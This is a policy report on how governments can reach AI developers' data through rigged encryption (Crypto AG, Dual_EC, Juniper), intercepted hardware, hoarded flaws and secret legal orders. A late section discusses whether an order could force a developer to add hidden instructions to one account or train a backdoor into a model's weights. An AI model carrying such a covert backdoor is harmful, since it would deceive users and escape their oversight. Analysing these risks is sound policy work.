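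According to the CIA history, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company's Western ties and never bought its machines. A rigged product works only against customers who trust the seller, so it is a better way to spy on friends and neutrals than on wary enemies.

Most of Crypto's employees knew nothing about this. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had gone to Damascus and fixed the weakness in Syria's machines. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months. In 1995 The Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines. Some customers suspended their contracts, but others, including Iran, kept buying.

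In November 2020, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto and that the company sold weak machines. The Swiss service later worked with the Americans and used the weakness itself, but Swiss ministers did not learn of this until 2019. The committee considered the cooperation lawful but said the Swiss government shared political responsibility. Over the years, three governments could therefore have read the messages of a foreign ministry that chose Crypto because Switzerland was neutral.

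### How Dual_EC works

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so encryption products include a random-number generator. The NSA designed one called Dual_EC, which became an American government standard in 2006. It uses two public constants, P and Q, and a secret number called the state, which changes with every use.

To produce a random number, the generator multiplies its state by Q. It then multiplies the same state by P to get the next state. Suppose that Q is 5, P is 15 and the state is 4. The output is 20, and the next state is 60. An eavesdropper sees only the 20, but one who knows that P is three times Q can multiply 20 by 3 to get the next state, 60. The eavesdropper can then work out the next output, 60 × 5 = 300, and every one after it.

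If P and Q were ordinary numbers, such as 15 and 5, anyone could divide one by the other and find the secret relation. They are points on an elliptic curve, where multiplication is easy but nobody has published a practical way to undo it. Only someone who chose the two points together would know the number d for which P = dQ. If the state is s, an eavesdropper who knows d can multiply the output sQ by d to get sP, which gives the next state.

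Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this attack in 2007. The generator holds back two of the 32 bytes of each output, but this gives little protection because the eavesdropper has to try only 65,536 possibilities for the missing bytes (Checkoway et al., 2018, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*).

### How Dual_EC became a standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved Dual_EC. NIST sets encryption standards for the civilian parts of the American government, and companies in many countries adopt them too. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) describes how the NSA first took the algorithm to two other standards bodies, where high fees or membership rules kept most academics out. NIST then relied on those bodies' work.

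Researchers told NIST that the Dual_EC algorithm might contain a back door. The NSA replied that users could choose their own constants and that it needed approval for its own devices that already used Dual_EC. NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but it didn't examine whether someone could have. It approved Dual_EC as one of four options.

Dual_EC was several orders of magnitude slower than the alternatives, so few engineers would have chosen it on its merits. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA, a maker of log-in tokens, $10 million to make Dual_EC the default random number generator in a widely used software toolkit. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

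In September 2013, leaked documents showed that the NSA was inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards. Within five days, NIST reopened Dual_EC, a random number generator, for public comment, and in April 2014 it dropped the algorithm. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew d, the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output, and nobody has published the number. But the leaked documents, the algorithm's odd design and the NSA's insistence on getting it approved make it very likely that the agency knew d.

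### Juniper

In 2008, the California company Juniper Networks added Dual_EC, with a Q of its own, to its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper later said this use of Dual_EC was safe, partly because the devices passed its output through a second generator before using it.

Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. The 2008 release had also lengthened a random number that each device sends unencrypted when it sets up a connection. The number grew from 20 bytes, which was too short for the attack, to 32, which was long enough. Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could therefore have read customers' traffic. Juniper has never explained how it chose Q, so it is unclear whether anyone knew d.

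In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point, presumably one whose d the intruder knew. The intruder could then decrypt customers' traffic, and anyone who had known the old d no longer could. No test of the devices would have revealed this tiny change, because the output still looked random. Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015. To check that the attack worked, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted connections using only recorded traffic.

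According to a Bloomberg investigation, carried by The Star as *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details* (2021), the breach potentially exposed telecoms companies and American military agencies to years of spying. In a copy of the article on the BreachExchange mailing list, Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual_EC, and that the company added it to please a large customer despite some engineers' concerns. According to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, was responsible for the 2012 change.

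Juniper itself told members of Congress in 2020 that a national government had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA, but did not name the government, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. CyberScoop notes that nobody has publicly confirmed who was responsible.

According to ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), Dual_EC was meant to be what intelligence officials call NOBUS ("nobody but us"), a weakness that only they can use. The mathematics may well have met that aim, but the intruder at Juniper could get around it just by changing a constant. In a product with no such weakness, the intruder would have had to make much larger changes, which Juniper's engineers would have been more likely to notice.

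The NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the incident, but later said it could not find the report. *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (Schneier, 2020) quotes former intelligence officials who told Reuters that the agency wrote new rules after the Snowden leaks to reduce the risks of such back doors. The NSA would not tell Wyden what the rules were, but their existence suggests that it had not given up back doors altogether.

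### Equipment altered in transit

An intelligence service can also alter equipment after it leaves the factory. Glenn Greenwald's *No Place to Hide*, published in May 2014, includes an NSA document from June 2010 that describes how the agency did this. The NSA diverted shipments of servers and routers on their way to its targets, took them to a secret location and installed hidden beacons. Staff then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. In one case, a beacon connected back to the NSA several months later, which gave the agency a way to explore the target's network. Photographs with the document show people opening a box marked with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment.

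Leaked documents name Syria's state telecoms company as one target of the NSA's interception of equipment in transit. They do not establish that the NSA altered equipment bound for a company in a friendly country, but the method would work on any parcel the agency could divert, and it works without the maker's knowledge. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship equipment for sensitive customers to unrelated addresses so that an interceptor wouldn't know which boxes to open.

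Altering a shipment endangers far fewer people than weakening an encryption standard, because each shipment affects a single buyer. But someone has to open each box to plant a beacon, and the buyer might find it and keep it as evidence, which can't happen with a passive tap on a cable.

### EternalBlue and the choice to disclose

The NSA also lost control of a flaw that it had found rather than planted. Its tool EternalBlue exploited a mistake in how Windows computers share files. According to The Washington Post, the agency used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue the next month.

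Other states soon used EternalBlue. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used it to lock files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting around a third of England's National Health Service trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Computers with Microsoft's March fix were safe from EternalBlue, though NotPetya had other ways to spread. Much of the cost of the two attacks fell on organizations in allied countries, including British hospitals and the Danish shipping company Maersk.

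An agency that finds such a flaw must either tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep the flaw for spying. In the United States, officials from several agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for which the NSA provides the secretariat. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it did not say whether it had used them before disclosing them.

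The choice depends partly on how soon someone else will find the same flaw. RAND researchers who studied about 200 zero-days estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover 5.7% of them within a year, which implies about a 25% chance of a second discovery within five years. A Harvard study from the same year put the rate at 15% or more per year, or at least 56% over five years. Both estimates predate AI models that search for flaws, so the true rate is probably higher now. Neither estimate covers theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue.

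### The Data Encryption Standard

Some suspicions about the NSA have turned out to be wrong. In the 1970s, the American government chose an IBM design as its Data Encryption Standard (DES) after the NSA evaluated it. The design contained tables of numbers that nobody publicly explained, and many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in them.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small changes in a message affect the encrypted result. DES resisted it much better than similar ciphers. Don Coppersmith, an IBM designer, revealed in 1994 that IBM had known about the attack by 1974, had chosen DES's tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA. According to an internal NSA history, the agency helped strengthen the tables, so it probably deserves some of the credit.

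However, the critics were right about the key length. According to Kostyuk and Landau, the same history confirms that the NSA pressed for a 56-bit key instead of the 64 bits that IBM wanted. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so losing eight bits cut the work of trying them all by a factor of 256. In 1998 a $250,000 machine found a DES key in 56 hours. A comparable search for a 64-bit key would have taken about 20 months.

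The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein takes a harsher view on the cr.yp.to blog (2022), arguing from NSA records that the agency adopted a policy of sabotaging public standards. The short key supports his view, but the stronger tables don't fit it well. More plausibly, the NSA wanted to block a clever attack that a foreign rival might discover, while leaving open an expensive one that only a rich agency could then afford. That would have been a "nobody but us" weakness that depended on money, and it lasted about two decades.

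### What AI developers buy

Frontier developers buy most of their equipment from friendly countries. Nvidia designs most of their AI chips in California, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. American companies such as Cisco and Arista make much of their networking equipment, and American and Israeli companies supply much of their security software. Avoiding Chinese suppliers reduces the risk from China, but it leaves developers with products that American or Israeli agencies could more easily influence.

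There is no public evidence that a friendly government has put a back door in a product that AI developers now use. But such operations did not end with the Cold War. In September 2024, pagers that Israeli intelligence had sold to Hezbollah through front companies exploded across Lebanon. An AI developer faces much less danger than Hezbollah did, but it would find it just as hard to trace who owns every company in its supply chain.

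A weak random-number generator would be especially useful to an intelligence service targeting a developer, because a 32-byte key can protect two terabytes of model weights. If the service could predict that key, it could decrypt a stolen copy that the developer believed was unreadable. It would still need to get the copy and, with a back door like Dual_EC, see some of the generator's output. If the weakness were in the devices that link data centres, the service might get both by recording the setup of the connection along with the weights.

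Network equipment for a new data centre is also a tempting target for interception. Developers often announce the site in advance, deliveries go on for months, and one altered switch among thousands would be hard to find. The US government has the best access to shipments within the United States, though it would need legal authority to tamper with an American company's equipment. Shipments to a data centre abroad may pass through several other countries.

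Foreign developers have more reason than American ones to worry about American chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. That May, American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. A location check would be a public requirement and far less powerful than a back door, but an intruder might take over a feature designed for someone else, as happened at Juniper.

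### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged owners of the most sensitive American systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The call followed private warnings from AI companies, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

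The companies had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

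Outsiders have tried to guess which algorithms are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Schneier heard the same about one of these curves, P-256, from a source he considered reliable. Juniper's version of Dual_EC used P-256. If the weakness makes it practical to undo multiplication on that curve, anyone who knows the method could work out d and use a back door built for a single agency.

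The NSA can urge everyone to replace flawed encryption and still exploit the flaw to read the traffic of those who are slow to do so. A mathematical weakness takes much longer to fix than a mistake in Windows, because every product that uses the algorithm has to change. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. Upgrading also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later, and American agencies can do the same.

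Keeping the details secret hinders criminals while companies upgrade, but it also leaves the agencies that know the details with an advantage over those that don't. Governments without the details, including friendly ones, have to replace their encryption without knowing which parts are most urgent.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, it kept them secret until private companies found them too. If it didn't, the companies gave their home government knowledge it could use against other countries' communications. In both cases, the discoveries weaken the argument for keeping such flaws secret. The joint statement doesn't say that the two companies found the same weaknesses, but two separate teams made progress on the same kind of problem within months, and others will probably follow.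 Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones.

The NSA is reportedly considering a first look at new flaws, which would let it act on them, for defence or for spying, before anyone else could fix them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in such work. The companies have reportedly paused some of this work at the NSA's request. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research.

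The findings also make the developers' files more valuable to allied services. An ally that doesn't know the details could learn from those files which algorithms to attack and how. If the method proved practical, the ally might then decrypt traffic it had recorded years earlier, including the developers' traffic.

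## Secret legal orders for data and for changes to systems

A government with legal power over a company can order it to hand over data or change its systems, and forbid it to tell anyone. The government then doesn't need to tap the company's cables or rig the products it buys. A few of the company's lawyers and engineers know about the access, but customers and most staff are as unaware of it as they would be of a tap.

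### Section 702 and PRISM

The most important American power of this kind is Section 702, which was added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American companies without a court order for each person. The government says Section 702 supplies information for over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (Michigan Public, 2026).

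Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets rules for choosing targets and handling the data collected. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve it for up to a year. The government can then send companies directives to help, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. Analysts choose the individual targets, who numbered an estimated 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

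PRISM is the NSA's name for collecting data from internet companies under this law. Slides leaked by Edward Snowden in June 2013 listed nine companies that had joined, from Microsoft in 2007 to Apple in 2012. One slide described collection "directly from the servers", but the companies denied giving the NSA direct access. An official watchdog's 2014 account largely supports their denial. The government sends the company a selector, such as an email address, and the company must hand over that account's communications.

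If an American writes to a target, the agencies get that message too. By its own count, the FBI searched this material for Americans' communications 7,413 times in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Campaigners want to require the FBI to get a warrant for these searches, but that would protect only Americans.

A company can ask the surveillance court to set a directive aside, but it usually has to comply in the end. Yahoo refused a directive in 2008 and lost in court. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) puts the fines for refusing a valid directive at $250,000 a day or more.

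Another company won in court in 2022. The government had ordered it to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court ruled that the company did not count as a communications provider for one of its services, and an appeal court agreed in 2023 (emptywheel's *FISC Rules that [Redacted] Is Not Subject to FISA 702*). The company's name is redacted in the published opinions, but The New York Times reported that the case concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

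Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to cover any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the change lets the government compel help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies". The Biden administration promised to apply the wider definition only to the type of company in the court case, but the law contains no such limit. If the Times was right, that type of company houses AI developers' servers. The government could send a directive to the data centre, and the developer might never hear of it.

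Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but directives issued under it remain in force until they expire. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March, so collection can continue until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) adds that companies are still protected from lawsuits if they comply and risk contempt of court if they don't.

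Senator Mike Rounds wants to revive the law by attaching it to the annual defence bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before the new Congress sits, because he expects it to pass "a very different 702". Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November. If it does nothing, then after March the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Agencies might then collect more of their data abroad, where they need no such order, as they did with MUSCULAR.

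### National security letters

The FBI can demand some records without going to a judge. A senior FBI official signs a national security letter, certifying that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can use the letter to obtain a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the content of messages. At an AI developer, this could reveal who owns an account but not what they asked the model.

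Most letters come with a gag order, which an FBI official can impose by certifying that disclosure might cause harm. Since 2015, a company that objects can make the government justify the gag in court, and the FBI must reconsider gags after three years and when an investigation ends. Before that, gags could last much longer. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not publish its full contents until 2015.

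### British and Australian notices

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. This can include removing encryption that the company applied itself. The authorities still need a warrant or other authorisation to get anyone's data. A judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) has to approve the notice, and the company can't reveal it without permission.

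Britain can give notices to foreign companies with British users. Amendments in 2024 also let ministers require companies to report planned changes that might reduce the authorities' access. A company that asks for a review of a notice must not make such changes during the review.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 provides for one kind of voluntary request and two kinds of compulsory notice. A technical assistance notice requires a company to give help it can already provide, while a technical capability notice requires it to build something new. Neither notice can require a company to create a "systemic weakness", which the Act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology, but a weakness aimed at a particular person's devices or accounts doesn't count as systemic. Critics doubt that engineers can always create a targeted weakness without also creating a systemic one.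 In the law's first years, Australian police forces reported making only voluntary requests, though companies may have agreed to them because they knew a compulsory notice could follow.

| Order | Who issues it | What it reaches | Who reviews it | What the company may say | How it can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 702 directive | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | Communications of foreigners abroad, and help in collecting them | Surveillance court approves yearly rules, not each target | Totals in broad bands | Petition to the surveillance court, then appeal |
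| US national security letter | Senior FBI official | Account holder's identity and billing records | No judge, unless someone goes to court | Usually only totals in broad bands | Federal court, against the letter or the gag |
| British technical capability notice | Home Secretary | The company's ability to carry out warrants | Judicial commissioner, in advance | Nothing without permission | Review by the minister; Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
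| Australian technical assistance notice | Head of a police or security agency | Help the company can already give | No judge in advance | Totals over at least six months | Consultation, then court |
| Australian technical capability notice | Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | New capabilities, within the limit on systemic weaknesses | No judge in advance | Totals over at least six months | Assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, then court |

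### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016, a judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the security of one of its phones. The phone belonged to the employer of Syed Farook, who, with his wife, had killed 14 people in San Bernardino the previous December. Apple had already given the FBI backups of the phone from its servers, but the last one dated from October, and the FBI wanted the data on the phone itself.

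The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode, and it made users wait longer and longer between guesses. The FBI wanted a version of the operating system that removed these protections and let a computer enter the guesses. At roughly 80 milliseconds per guess, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes. The FBI could not write the software itself, because iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed.

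The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was and whether the FBI needed the help. The government argued that Apple was closely connected to the case because it had made the phone and controlled its software, and that the work was modest. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

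Apple replied that the telephone company had used equipment it already had, while Apple would have to create something it considered dangerous. It also argued that Congress had declined to pass a law requiring such help, and that forcing engineers to write code was compelled speech. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, warned that other cases would follow. On 29 February, a judge in Brooklyn sided with Apple in a similar case about a drug dealer's phone, mainly because Congress had not granted the power to order such help.

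The FBI dropped the San Bernardino case in March after paying an outside company to break into the phone. As the law firm Jones Walker notes, no court therefore resolved whether the Act can make a company change the security of its own product. The Brooklyn ruling is a serious argument that it can't, but it binds no other court. Unlike a company under a secret order, Apple could rally public support, because the government had made its demand in open court.

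### Apple and Britain

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read backups and other data that users anywhere in the world store in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to most of this data. When a customer turns on Advanced Data Protection, most of the keys exist only on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users two weeks after the report.

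American officials objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. In August 2025 she announced that Britain had backed down, but the Financial Times later reported a second notice, which apparently covered only British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple went back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to challenge the second notice.

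For almost two years, British ministers would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed. On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). The tribunal found that adversaries would learn little from official confirmation, partly because newspapers had already reported the notice. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the tribunal inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind some of these reports.

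The notice's content is still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues that the Act may not let ministers regulate the privacy features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than necessary. The government says that Apple has helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

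In the meantime, Britain has much of what it wanted at home. New British users can't turn the feature on, and Apple says existing users will eventually have to turn it off, though it had set no deadline by 19 November. The public noticed because Apple had to withdraw the feature. A developer that has always been able to read its customers' conversations has no such feature to withdraw, so a similar notice could go unnoticed.

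### Which orders reach conversations

American police already use warrants to get suspects' stored conversations from AI developers. In September 2025, federal investigators obtained a warrant for the account of a ChatGPT user suspected of running child abuse websites. They didn't know the user's name, but the suspect had told an undercover agent about a prompt asking what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The warrant identified the account by that prompt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The FBI has also served a warrant on xAI for a suspect's prompts.

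It is less certain whether the police *need* a warrant. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that they do, because prompts and answers are "contents of electronic communications" under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The surveillance lawyers Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell agree that the term covers prompts. But in 2024 a California appeals court held that the Act didn't cover companies that also use customers' messages for their own business. On that reading, a developer that trains on its users' chats might fall outside the Act.

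The Constitution might still protect users' chatbot histories, but no federal court had ruled on this by May 2026. Lawyers on a panel summarised by Perkins Coie warned that people who use chatbots with outside plug-ins may have a weaker privacy claim, because more companies can see their data. The Supreme Court has since ruled in Chatrie, a case about phone location records, but Best Lawyers says the ruling doesn't by itself protect prompts.

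If Pfefferkorn is right that OpenAI is a provider whose American users are entitled to a warrant, the government can also direct OpenAI to hand over the conversations of foreign users abroad without one, because Section 702's main definitions of a provider come from the same body of law. Even if Pfefferkorn is wrong, the wider definition of 2024 probably covers OpenAI. Section 702's text fits a chatbot account almost as well as an email account, though there is no public confirmation that any AI developer has received a Section 702 directive.

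Britain and Australia can probably use their laws to obtain stored conversations too. The British Act covers services that help people create, manage or store communications, and the Australian one covers almost any online service with a user in Australia. Both Acts still require a warrant or similar permission to obtain the content of those conversations.

A company that receives an order for data can hand over only what it has kept. OpenAI normally deletes conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them, but in May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered it to preserve them, and the obligation lasted until September. The preservation order was public and had nothing to do with spying, but it increased the amount of data that any government with a valid order could request.

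### Whether an order could reach weights

None of the American powers described above clearly lets the government take an American developer's weights just because it wants a copy. A national security letter covers only customer records. Section 702 can't target American companies, and a developer's weights aren't a foreign customer's communications. A search warrant could cover weights as evidence of a crime, such as theft, but only if a judge first found good reason to believe a crime had occurred.

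A developer could also demand payment, because the Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI tried a related argument against a California law on disclosing training data. According to Lawfare, a federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that the required disclosures threatened any trade secrets, and xAI appealed. The argument would be stronger against a demand for a full set of weights, which would threaten far more than a summary of training data does. But if the argument succeeded, the developer would be paid and might still have to hand over the weights.

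Foreign developers have less protection. If Mistral kept weights in an account with an American cloud company, the NSA could argue that Mistral is a foreign entity abroad and that the account contains foreign intelligence. The legal definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American security, and weights used by the French armed forces might qualify. This reading is plausible, but no published ruling has tested it. The reading would be harder to apply to weights encrypted with keys only Mistral holds.

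British law comes closer to letting the state take weights directly. The Investigatory Powers Act allows "equipment interference" warrants, which authorise the state to hack into equipment to obtain communications "or any other information". This wording seems to cover weights stored on a server in London. A minister can issue a warrant to an intelligence agency on national security grounds, with a judicial commissioner's approval, and telecoms operators have to help where practicable. It is less clear whether Google DeepMind or its data centre counts as a telecoms operator that would have to help. The government would also have to show that taking the weights was necessary and proportionate, which is hard if it could ask to test the model instead.

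### Whether an order could change a model

Copying one suspect's conversations as they happen is the easiest change to justify. American wiretap orders already require providers to give technical help, and a chatbot provider is much like an email provider in this respect. But in 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the FBI could not make a company eavesdrop through its in-car emergency system, because doing so stopped the emergency service from working. Secretly copying a chat wouldn't interfere with a chatbot in that way.

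Searching everyone's conversations for a phrase is a bigger step, but it has a partial precedent. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to scan all its customers' incoming email on behalf of American intelligence. The New York Times reported that the surveillance court had ordered a search for a digital signature linked to a terrorist group, and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filters for spam and child abuse images. According to Reuters, Yahoo's security team discovered the software and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems.

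AI developers already run automated checks on conversations to catch misuse. Adding another search would probably take a few engineers a few days, so a developer would struggle to make Apple's argument that the work was too burdensome. It could still argue that searching millions of people's conversations to find one person is unconstitutional.

Australian law comes nearest to an explicit power to change a model for one person. It can require a company to modify a service and to conceal that it has done something covertly. An agency with a suitable warrant could plausibly make a developer add a hidden instruction to one suspect's account, such as telling the model to record files it would normally discard. Retraining the model for everyone would probably count as a systemic weakness, which the law does not let agencies demand. A British notice could plausibly require a developer to keep the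 ability to read conversations, which would prevent it from adopting hardware that hides them from its own staff. Because such a notice is about helping with warrants, the government could much less plausibly use it to dictate what the model says.

It is a matter of speculation whether a government could secretly order a developer to train a backdoor into its weights. The United States might invoke the All Writs Act or Section 702's broad wording on "assistance", but both require a link to authorised collection, and no published case involves a similar order. A court might also see retraining as a stronger case of compelled speech than Apple's, since it would change the text the model produces. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare about the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic, distinguishes demanding an existing model without contractual limits from demanding a retrained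 one. The second demand raises the question of whether the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies, can compel a company to supply a product it doesn't make.

A government can get more than these powers allow, because a company might agree to any of these changes without an order, and the government can press it openly through export rules or contracts.

### When one country's order breaks another's law

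A secret order can leave a company unable to obey every law that applies to it. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers from giving message content directly to foreign governments, although British law may require them to. Congress acknowledged in findings reprinted in the U.S. Code (2018) that providers face "potential conflicting legal obligations". The CLOUD Act of 2018 lifts the American ban for countries with a suitable agreement. Britain has had one since 2022 and Australia since 2024. British orders under the agreement must concern serious crime and can't target Americans, which is one reason a worldwide demand to Apple alarmed officials in Washington.

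Conflicts with European law are harder to resolve. The CLOUD Act also requires American providers to produce data they control, wherever it is stored. But EU privacy law generally doesn't recognise foreign orders for personal data unless they rest on an international agreement, and companies that transfer data unlawfully risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French approval.

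Suppose an American developer stores a German hospital's conversations in Frankfurt and receives a secret American directive for them. The American court will know at once if the developer refuses, and can fine it every day, but the German regulator will probably never find out if it complies, because the developer can't tell anyone. Secrecy therefore gives the developer a reason to obey the government that issued the order, even where the other country's fine is larger. Australian law partly addresses this by giving a company a defence if complying with an order in another country would break that country's law.

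### What transparency reports disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish counts of government requests for user data. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024 and gave information on 132 accounts, according to Forbes. In March 2026 Pfefferkorn still called OpenAI's numbers "shockingly minuscule" for a company whose products more than a tenth of the world's population uses every week. OpenAI says it requires a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing content to law enforcement. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval.

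These counts reflect ordinary police work fairly well but intelligence collection poorly. American law lets companies report national security orders only in bands, such as 0–249 for all types combined, so a developer with no orders would publish the same figure as one with 249. The number of orders is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. For one half-year, Google reported fewer than 500 FISA requests for content, covering roughly 100,000 accounts, but did not report how many of the account holders used its AI products.

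Some of the bands also require a company to wait 540 days before its reports can include the first surveillance order it receives for a new platform. In that time, a chatbot could go from launch to hundreds of millions of users. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers, but a federal appeals court upheld the restrictions in 2023.

Companies' transparency reports usually count demands for data, so an order to change a system may not appear in them. Apple could not have listed the British notice without permission. Australian law lets a company publish how many notices it has received, but not what they required. Customers will therefore learn almost nothing from a developer's transparency report about whether the developer has secretly altered a model or added monitoring.

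## Companies' secret cooperation with their own intelligence services

A company can also help its own government voluntarily, so the government needs neither a legal order nor a break-in. A few executives or technicians agree to hand something over without their colleagues or customers knowing. The two best-documented American cases each began with a visit from officials, who were about to lose a wartime power in 1945 and had just gained one in 2001.

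### Operation SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship law gave the American military access to all international telegrams. In August 1945, with that access about to end, the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep providing it voluntarily. The fullest account is the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, from the Senate's 1975–76 investigation of the intelligence agencies.

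An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused" the Army's request. A vice president of Western Union agreed to it, unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The Army's representatives then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that the company would not want to be the only one refusing. ITT's president agreed the same day, provided the Attorney General approved, and RCA's president was willing on much the same terms.

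The companies' lawyers all advised against copying messages for the government. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade telegraph staff to divulge messages. The executives also feared their workers' union, which often reported even minor breaches of the regulations. Copying nevertheless began within weeks, although investigators never found a document in which the Attorney General gave the assurance the companies wanted. In March 1946 an Army officer noted that only two or three people at each of two companies knew about the copying.

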